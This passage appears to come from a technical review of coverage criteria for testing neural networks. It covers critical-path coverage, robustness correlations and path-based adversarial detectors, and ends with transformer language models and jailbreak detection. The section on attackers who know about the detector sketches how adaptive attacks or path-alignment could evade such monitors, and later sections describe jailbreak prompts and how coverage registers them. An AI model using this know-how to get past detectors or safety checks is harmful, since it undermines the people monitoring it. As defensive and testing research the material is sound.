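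Exact proofs are much harder for a real network because neurons switch on and off as the input varies within the perturbation set. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) reports that Reluplex, an early verification tool, worked on networks with 8 layers and 300 ReLU neurons.

Dong and colleagues used two measures that take less computation. One is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast any score can change. In each fully connected layer, the tester adds up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and keeps the largest sum, then multiplies these sums across layers. The toy network's constant is 5 × 14 = 70, so changing the inputs by 0.01 moves a score by at most 0.7. Two scores could move towards each other at that rate, so the constant guarantees the answer on (0.3, 0.8) only for changes below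 1/140, or about 0.007. The true limit is about 0.067, nearly ten times as large.

The other measure, the CLEVER score, statistically estimates how far an input must move before the network's answer can change. It is usually less pessimistic but comes with no guarantee. A low Lipschitz constant or a high CLEVER score indicates a robust network.

### The same network with low and high coverage

Suppose a tester runs the toy network on (0, 1) alone, which gives 67% neuron coverage of the hidden layer. Adding (0, −1) raises coverage to 100%, but the weights are the same and the network still fails on (0.37, 0.73). Coverage depends on the test suite as well as the network, so choosing different tests can change it without affecting the network's robustness.

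High coverage could still be useful as evidence if a network that passed such a suite were unlikely to fail nearby. The toy example shows why this may not work. The failing input (0.37, 0.73) activates the same neurons as (0.3, 0.8) and puts each of them in the same third of its range. Even its critical path at α = 0.7 is the same, {A}. A suite that already contained (0.3, 0.8) would gain no neuron coverage or 3-multisection coverage from the failure. (SNPC might still register it, because the tester would now compare the path with class 2's abstract paths.)

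*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), the paper by Li's team discussed in the previous section, reports the same problem on a larger scale. Coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour into many small regions. Adversarial examples were found throughout these regions, while natural examples were sparse. Code coverage relies on the assumption that inputs exercising the same part of a program all pass or all fail. If nearly every region of a network's behaviour contains adversarial examples, one correct answer from a region is weak evidence that the network handles the rest of that region correctly.

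Yan and colleagues also attacked networks while limiting how much the adversarial images could change the coverage. The attacks still succeeded almost 100% of the time on every network and dataset. An attacker can therefore fool a network without moving it into a state that would be new under the older criteria.

### Correlations across a hundred networks

Dong and colleagues looked instead for a statistical link between coverage and robustness. They trained 25 networks from four families (LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet), 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network in three ways and retrained a copy on each set of adversarial images, which brought the total to 100 networks. They then measured eight coverage criteria on the standard test images and compared them with the robustness measures. The study took over 6,100 hours of GPU time.

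They used Kendall's τ, which compares how two measures rank the same networks. τ is the share of pairs of networks that the measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of −0.29 means the measures put about 65% of pairs in opposite orders.

Neuron coverage correlated negatively with CLEVER scores (−0.16 to −0.29), so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. It had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. No other criterion had a significant correlation with robustness on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, *k*-multisection coverage, top-*k* neuron coverage and likelihood-based surprise also correlated negatively with CLEVER scores. The only positive correlation was a weak one for strong neuron activation coverage, the share of neurons that the tests push above their training maximum.

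This study held the test images fixed and varied the networks, so it can't show what happens when a tester improves a test suite. Coverage also depends heavily on a network's design. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured coverage in ten networks of different depths. For each training dataset, they used the same 10,000 test images on every network. The table gives some of their results.

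| Network | Data | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.45 | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.9 | *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | MNIST | 35.7% | 23.8% | 35.4% |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 77.1% | 64.3% | 24.5% |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 21.3% | 68.1% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 17.1% | 55.2% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | 43.1% | 58.3% |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 20.4% | 57.7% |

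On the same digits, LeNet-5 has much higher neuron coverage than LeNet-1 but lower *k*-multisection coverage. ResNet50's neuron coverage is slightly higher than ResNet18's at a threshold of 0.45 but less than half as high at 0.9. Li and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage falls as networks get deeper, but in their own LeNet results it rises.

Coverage measurements can also differ for the same network design. In one study, LeNet-1's neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 23.8%, less than half of Pei and colleagues' figure for the same images.

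Differences in architecture probably explain much of the correlation that Dong and colleagues found. A family of networks might combine low robustness with high neuron coverage for reasons unrelated to testing, which would produce a negative correlation. Some of the correlations varied between families, and GoogLeNet often showed the opposite trend to the others. The results are good evidence that a tester can't compare the robustness of two networks by comparing their coverage, but they don't show that raising coverage does harm.

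### Retraining on inputs that raise coverage

When a test fails, a programmer can correct the faulty line and leave the rest of the program alone, but retraining a neural network can change all of its weights at once. Dong and colleagues suggest that the retrained network may be so different that it is effectively a new one. Better tests might therefore not lead to a more robust network, even when they expose real faults.

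To check this, they compared how much each retrained network's coverage rose when they added the adversarial images to the test set with how much its robustness rose after retraining. They found no correlation for any criterion except top-*k* neuron coverage, which correlated negatively with CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10. With 42 retrained networks on MNIST and 33 on CIFAR-10, a correlation has to be above about 0.2 to be significant, so they could have missed a weak link. They also took their images from standard attacks rather than selecting them for coverage.

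Yan and colleagues selected training images for coverage, using eight networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They generated a large pool of adversarial images and added the 250 that raised coverage most to the training data. They repeated this until they had added 2,500 images, and retrained the network on each of the ten enlarged training sets.

Coverage increased as the training set grew, but robustness rose and fell without a clear trend. Across all the networks, the correlations between 12 coverage settings and 11 measures of attack results ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. For the simplest measure, the share of adversarial images that the network misclassified, they ranged from −0.2 to 0.2. But the extra images made up only about 4% of the enlarged MNIST training set, which may have been too few to change robustness much.

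### Comparison with adversarial training

Yan and colleagues also compared coverage-guided retraining with ordinary adversarial training. In coverage-guided retraining, they added images from coverage-guided tools to the training data. In adversarial training, they used PGD, the gradient attack from the previous section, to make new adversarial images against the current network at each training step. The table gives each network's accuracy afterwards on coverage-guided images and under PGD attack.

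| Data and network | Coverage-guided retraining: coverage-guided images | Coverage-guided retraining: PGD | Adversarial training: coverage-guided images | Adversarial training: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 90.3% | 0% | 91.3% | 19.2% |
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 90.1% | 0% | 88.9% | 9.6% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 91.0% | 0% | 90.1% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 40.9% |
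| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 60.5% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| SVHN, first network | 83.0% | 0% | 71.3% | 46.6% |
| SVHN, second network | 77.7% | 0.1% | 66.7% | 44.6% |
| SVHN, third network | 84.5% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 50.6% |

After coverage-guided retraining, which failed on VGG-16, that network did no better than guessing among ten classes, and the other seven had almost no robustness to PGD attacks. Adversarial training made all eight networks more robust to PGD but lowered their accuracy on ordinary images by about 1 to 6 percentage points.

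Coverage-guided retraining did raise accuracy on coverage-guided images, by 1.1 to 6.9 points in the seven networks that trained properly. These images include changes such as blur and rotation, which a car's camera is far more likely to encounter than a PGD attack. Adversarial training on SVHN lowered accuracy on the same kind of images by about 5 points. Yan and colleagues conclude that each kind of training protects only against its own kind of attack, although adversarial training also helped slightly with coverage-guided images on MNIST.

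According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which replicated and extended this work, Yan and colleagues showed that the coverage-driven method was less effective than the gradient-based one at both uncovering defects and improving robustness. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the two methods use different kinds of image and adversarial training has the further advantage of updating its images as the network changes. A fairer test would make all the images the same way, then compare those that raise coverage with those that don't.

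None of these experiments tested SNPC or ANPC. Xie and colleagues cite Dong and colleagues' result as one reason for designing a better criterion, but their experiments measure errors in a suite and output impartiality, not the network's robustness. A researcher could run the fairer test with SNPC by retraining one copy of a network on altered images that fill new buckets and another on the same number of altered images that don't, then attacking both copies. The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues still lists the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

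### Recognizing adversarial inputs by their paths

The evidence is better when researchers use paths to examine individual inputs. *Understanding adversarial robustness via critical attacking route* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021), whose team included two researchers who also led the work on NPC, studied the route of neurons through which adversarial noise spreads. Constraining this route weakened the noise and made the network more robust, and images that stimulated its neurons more strongly were easier to turn into adversarial examples. The study directly links a kind of path to robustness, but the gain came from changing how the network behaves, not from covering more paths.

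Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, use paths to detect adversarial images. Their method starts at the winning class's neuron and finds the smallest set *K* of incoming connections that supplies at least a share θ of its value:

$$\sum_{k \in K} n_k\, w_k \ge \theta \cdot n_p$$

Here $n_p$ is the value of the winning neuron, $n_k$ is the output of the neuron feeding each connection, and $w_k$ is that connection's weight. The method repeats this for every neuron it selects, back to the input, so an unbroken chain connects each selected neuron to the answer. NPC's definition doesn't require such a chain.

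Next, they merge the paths of all correctly classified training images in a class. A connection belongs to the class path if it is on at least one of them. To check a new image, they calculate how much of its path lies on the path of its predicted class:

$$J = \frac{|S \cap S_c|}{|S|}$$

where *S* is the set of connections on the image's path and $S_c$ is the set on the class path. If 190 of an image's 200 connections are on the class path, the similarity is 0.95.

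On the toy network, the method can catch the failure at (0.37, 0.73). Suppose the training inputs for class 2 are (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1), and paths consist of hidden neurons instead of connections. With θ = 0.5, B is enough for both inputs, so the class path is {B}. The adversarial input's path is {A}, so its similarity to the class path is 0. With θ = 0.7, (0.1, −0.1) needs both neurons, and the class path becomes {A, B}. The adversarial input then has a similarity of 1, and the method misses it. A larger class path accepts more normal inputs, but it can also accept more adversarial ones.

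In LeNet-5, almost all normal test images had a similarity of 1, while most adversarial images had a lower similarity. On larger networks, Qiu and colleagues calculated similarity layer by layer. They also traced a second path from the runner-up class. The runner-up for an adversarial image is often its true class, so this second path looks more normal than a runner-up's path usually does. The detector combines the two sets of similarities in a weighted sum, with weights learned from 10% of the adversarial images.

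They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. On LeNet-5, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 for five attacks that could aim at any wrong class. On ImageNet, it was mostly 0.85 to 0.86 for AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for ResNet-50, with a low of 0.82 for one attack. The detector also recognized some attacks that were not in its training data.

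Part of this success depends on only a small section of the path. On AlexNet, detection of nearly every attack stopped improving once the path included the last three layers. On ResNet-50, extracting the path through only the layers needed for detection reduced the time per image from 68 seconds to 0.8, while the learned gates of Wang and colleagues took 406 seconds. Good detection therefore isn't evidence that the earlier part of the path describes the decision well.

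Zhao and colleagues use an even smaller path for detection, with one neuron per layer and one path per class. They select the paths by a process modelled on genetic evolution, using a mixture of normal and anomalous samples. They designed the method partly because earlier path-based detectors gave unstable results across types of attack and anomaly. A single neuron per layer can't account for much of a decision, since Xie and colleagues' critical paths took up 9% or more of each layer. It may still distinguish normal inputs from anomalous ones very well, because the method selects it for that purpose.

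### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows that a detector checks paths can try to fool both the classifier and the detector, but the attacks in Qiu and colleagues' main experiments target only the classifier. This is a serious gap because new defences often fail against attackers who adapt. Qiu and colleagues note that a slightly larger perturbation defeated MagNet, an earlier detector.

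In *Ptolemy*, Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) tested a later version of the method against adaptive attacks and report that it withstood them. Their main goal was speed. In ordinary software, extracting paths took 15.4 times as long as running AlexNet and 50.7 times as long as running ResNet-50. With a special compiler and hardware, one version of the detector added only 2% to the running time.

A path consists of yes-or-no choices about which neurons to include, so an attacker can't follow its gradient as PGD does with a class score. The adaptive attack used a smooth approximation of the path instead. It failed, which is encouraging, but an attack with a better approximation might succeed. DeepCNP's test generation is very similar to this attack, since it is designed to move an input's path towards the usual path of another class. If it works as Liu and colleagues intend, the same technique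 could defeat a path-based detector.

Such an attack would probably need a larger perturbation. In the earlier toy example, giving (0, −1) the usual class 3 path took a larger change than moving it to class 3. A detector could therefore make the whole system harder to fool, even if the classifier itself is no more robust.

### What a coverage score discards

Detection works because it compares each image with the typical path for its predicted class. SNPC starts from a similar comparison but records only which similarity buckets the suite has reached. If one suite contains a single adversarial image with a similarity of 0.2 in some layer, and another contains 300 of them, both fill the same bucket and get the same credit for that layer. A detector would flag one image in the first suite and might flag all 300 in the second.

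For a detector, a low similarity is a reason to distrust the network's answer on that image, whereas in SNPC it fills a gap in coverage. If adversarial images usually take unusual paths, that would help explain why SNPC rose when Xie and colleagues put more of them in a suite. Each network's weights, and therefore its robustness, stayed the same throughout that experiment.

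## Whether path coverage works for transformer language models

A tester can define a critical path in a transformer language model, but almost every step of NPC has to change because Xie and colleagues developed it for image classifiers. A language model takes a sequence of tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words. A model that generates text predicts one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

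### Relevance through attention

The simple relevance rule divides credit in proportion to activation times weight. Attention instead multiplies one activation (how much attention a token gets) by another (what that token contributes), so there is no fixed weight to use. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give half of the relevance to each factor. The attention shares come from softmax, a function that turns a row of scores into positive shares adding up to 1. For softmax they derive the rule

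$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is a score, $s_i$ is its share, and $R'$ is the relevance arriving from above. Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, which become shares of 0.88 and 0.12, and only the first share has any relevance, equal to 1. The first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives nothing. The other 0.76 goes to a constant term, because softmax produces equal shares even when every score is zero.

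NPC's rule for α assumes that the neurons' relevances add up to the winning score, which may therefore no longer be true. The shortcuts around each block cause a bigger problem. A block adds its result to the values it received, so much of the relevance can bypass it. If a value of 10 consists of 8 from earlier blocks and 2 from the current one, the neurons inside the current block share only a fifth of the relevance, and no set of them can reach the 70% that α = 0.7 requires. VGG16 and AlexNet have no such shortcuts. A tester could apply α to the relevance that enters each block, but then a block that hardly affects the answer might get as many critical neurons as one that largely determines it.

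The attention rules themselves did well in deletion tests. Achtibat and colleagues removed input tokens in order of relevance, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves of model confidence. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles, the gap was 10.93 for the attention rules, 7.85 for CP-LRP, an earlier adaptation of relevance propagation, and 0.18 for gradient times input. The method also scores every internal neuron in about the time of one backward pass.

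Relevance scores can depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives the three inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12 for (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 for 2 × (3 × 4). Setting any one input to zero changes the result by 24, so all three matter equally. Two programs that compute the same language model could therefore produce different critical paths.

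You and colleagues also found that CP-LRP, which sends no relevance through softmax, predicted the effect of removing a token from BERT, an early transformer, better than AttnLRP did. The two kinds of test favour different rules, so it isn't settled which rule a tester should use. The rules now cover the whole network. Early versions skipped the MLPs, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), so paths built from them would have missed the neurons there. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version that works on the graph of operations that automatic-differentiation software already builds, which should make it easier to apply to new architectures.

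### Many tokens and no fixed classes

The same neurons process every token, so a 20-token sentence produces 20 sets of activations. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) averages each neuron's activations over the tokens. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on the other 19, its average is 0.5, so it would count as inactive under a threshold of 0.75. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the activations on the last token of the prompt, because only that token has access to the whole prompt.

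Relevance offers a simpler way to define a single path for each predicted token. It starts from that token's score and spreads back over all the earlier tokens, so a tester can add up each neuron's relevance across them. A 200-token answer would still have 200 paths, because each token is a separate prediction.

NPC then compares each path with the abstract paths for the predicted class. This works for a model trained to classify text, such as one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. With two classes and 200 buckets per class, one review could cover up to 1/400 of the SNPC buckets. When a model generates free text, the closest equivalent of a class is the next token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so one prediction could cover at most one bucket in 6.4 million, and a million predictions could cover at most 16%. Tokens also make poor classes because the same answer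 can start with different tokens. Asked for the capital of France, a model might begin with "Paris" or "The", which would count as different classes.

Path alignment is also harder to apply to text. DeepCNP can change an image a little at a time until its path matches the target, but one word cannot be changed gradually into another. A tester would have to search through word substitutions and check that each one keeps the sentence's meaning.

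### Millions of neurons and missing training data

If a tester counts each token position separately, BERT has about 1.3 million values to track in its word representations and 2.4 million in its attention layers, for texts of up to 128 tokens. These figures follow from the dimensions in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022). The large number of values is less of a problem for SNPC, because its number of buckets doesn't depend on layer width.

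Building the abstract paths is harder, since NPC needs a path for every training input. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 prompts, by their estimate 0.0002% of the training data. At that rate, the full training set would take about 2.6 million terabytes. Critical paths are smaller, at one bit per neuron, but the tester would still have to run the model on the full training set. Many developers also keep their training data private. For a model fine-tuned on one task, a tester can use that task's training set instead. In Ren and colleagues' classification tasks, these sets had 25,000 to 550,000 texts.

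### An early attempt with important words

Sekhon and colleagues' criterion, MNCOVER, adapts *k*-multisection coverage to transformers and makes it more manageable by ignoring words that don't matter to the task. They train an extra layer in front of the model to learn which words and pairs of words its predictions depend on, then count only the activations that belong to those words. NPC also selects by importance, but it selects neurons rather than words, and does so separately for each input.

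They used MNCOVER to shorten suites of 1,500 sentences from CheckList, a tool that generates tests from templates, by dropping every sentence that added no coverage. This removed about 63% of the sentences on both BERT and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. The reported failure rate in the shortened suites rose by an average of 13.78 percentage points on BERT and 7.29 on RoBERTa, but those averages use the best of ten coverage thresholds for each kind of test. Averaged over all ten, the failure rate rose by 1.55 points on BERT and fell by 1.85 on RoBERTa. Deleting sentences at random would also leave the failure rate about the same, so the filter seems to have removed failing sentences at about the same rate as the others.

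The word selection also made little difference. Without it, the corresponding averages over all ten thresholds were a 1.10-point rise and a 1.10-point fall.

### Errors compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on models that included BERT, T5 (220 million parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion). The criteria included *k*-multisection coverage, neuron boundary coverage, neural coverage (NLC) and causality-aware coverage. Four of the six tasks involved classification: news topics, sentiment, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarization.

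Ren and colleagues left out NPC and importance-driven coverage because both need relevance propagation, which they considered often impractical for testing and limited to models that choose among fixed answers. They did not estimate how much computation either criterion needs, although they rejected others, including DeepPath, for needing too much. Their objection to relevance propagation looks outdated, since Achtibat and colleagues had already applied it to next-word prediction. Zhou and colleagues also excluded NPC, because it was designed for small networks, and Sekhon and colleagues did not test it. None of these studies shows whether critical-path coverage works on language models, so their results for other criteria are only indirect evidence.

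Ren and colleagues' first experiment included a control that NPC's experiment with known errors lacked. They began with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy contained noise, such as "Htow" for "How", that left the model's answer unchanged. The other contained similar noise, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", that made the model answer wrongly. They added each set of copies to the originals and measured how much coverage rose. The table gives the increases, in percentage points, for decoder-only models such as Llama 2.

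| Criterion | Noisy copies added | Erroneous copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Nearly all of the large rise in neuron boundary coverage came from altering the texts, whether or not the model got them wrong. Ren and colleagues found that errors added 0.32% to coverage across all the models and criteria. (They also give 0.28% in their results, and the increases they list for each type of model average 0.23 percentage points.) The difference was statistically significant in 16 of 33 comparisons, so errors seem to have a small effect of their own. A tester could hardly use this effect, because a few more harmless typos would raise coverage just as much.

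The criteria were much better at distinguishing varied test suites from repetitive ones. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two suites made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them, one the same size as the original set and one larger. They expected the originals to score highest and the smaller repetitive suite lowest, and this happened in 26 of 33 classification cases. The originals scored higher than the larger repetitive suite in 30 of 33 cases. This comparison is the most informative because the original set was smaller, so its higher scores can't be explained by size.

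Another test compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. On Llama 2, doubling the texts from one class raised neuron boundary coverage from 31.3% to 32.7%, while splitting the 5,000 texts between two classes raised it to 45.0%.

Finally, they used coverage to guide a fuzzing loop that replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words. Each method produced 10,000 texts from 1,000 seeds.

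| Guide | Adversarial texts among 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

The reported gain of 4.56% is in percentage points (20.45% minus 15.89%), so the combined guide found 29% more adversarial texts than random changes did. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which matches none of these results. Neuron coverage alone found 15 more texts than random changes did, a difference that chance could easily produce. The combined guide took about 265 seconds, but Ren and colleagues give no time for random changes, which might have found as many adversarial texts in the same time.

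### Recognizing harmful prompts

Several teams have used coverage to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. Zhou and colleagues tested four models with up to 27 billion parameters, starting with 1,500 ordinary prompts. Adding 500 jailbreaks raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by an average of 15.2%, compared with 3.2% for 500 paraphrases of the original prompts. Undisguised harmful requests raised it by 6.2%, so much of the effect probably comes from the unusual wording of the disguise. The comparison with paraphrases also favours the jailbreaks because paraphrases repeat the same subjects, so 500 new ordinary prompts would have been a better control.

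They also trained a detector on the models' internal activity. It distinguished jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an average accuracy of 93.6%. Like the path-based detectors for adversarial images, it classifies one input at a time.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tested how ordinary prompts affect coverage. For their own criteria, they record the model's internal states on 100 harmful prompts, find the 64 directions in which those states vary most, and measure coverage only along those directions. The table gives average increases in coverage on three 7-billion-parameter models, using prompts from SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests.

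| Prompts added to a harmful suite | Wei and colleagues' six criteria | Five neuron-level criteria |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% |

The neuron-level scores rose most when the added prompts were unrelated to safety. That is acceptable for a general measure of variety, but it would mislead someone testing whether a model refuses harmful requests. The new criteria do better partly because Wei and colleagues used harmful prompts to choose the directions.

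*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, 2026) uses "coverage" to mean how well software tests check the requirements in a prompt that asks a model to write code. Generating tests guided by this measure uncovered over 30% more faults than using ordinary code coverage, but the faults were in the generated code rather than the model.

Wei and colleagues' method could be adapted to build abstract paths without classes or the original training data. They group their 100 prompts into 32 clusters by internal state, and a version of NPC could cluster the prompts' critical paths instead. It would need far more prompts, because 100 would give only about three paths per cluster. A neuron on two of the three would fall below a threshold of β = 0.7 or higher, so the abstract path would keep only the neurons that all three share.
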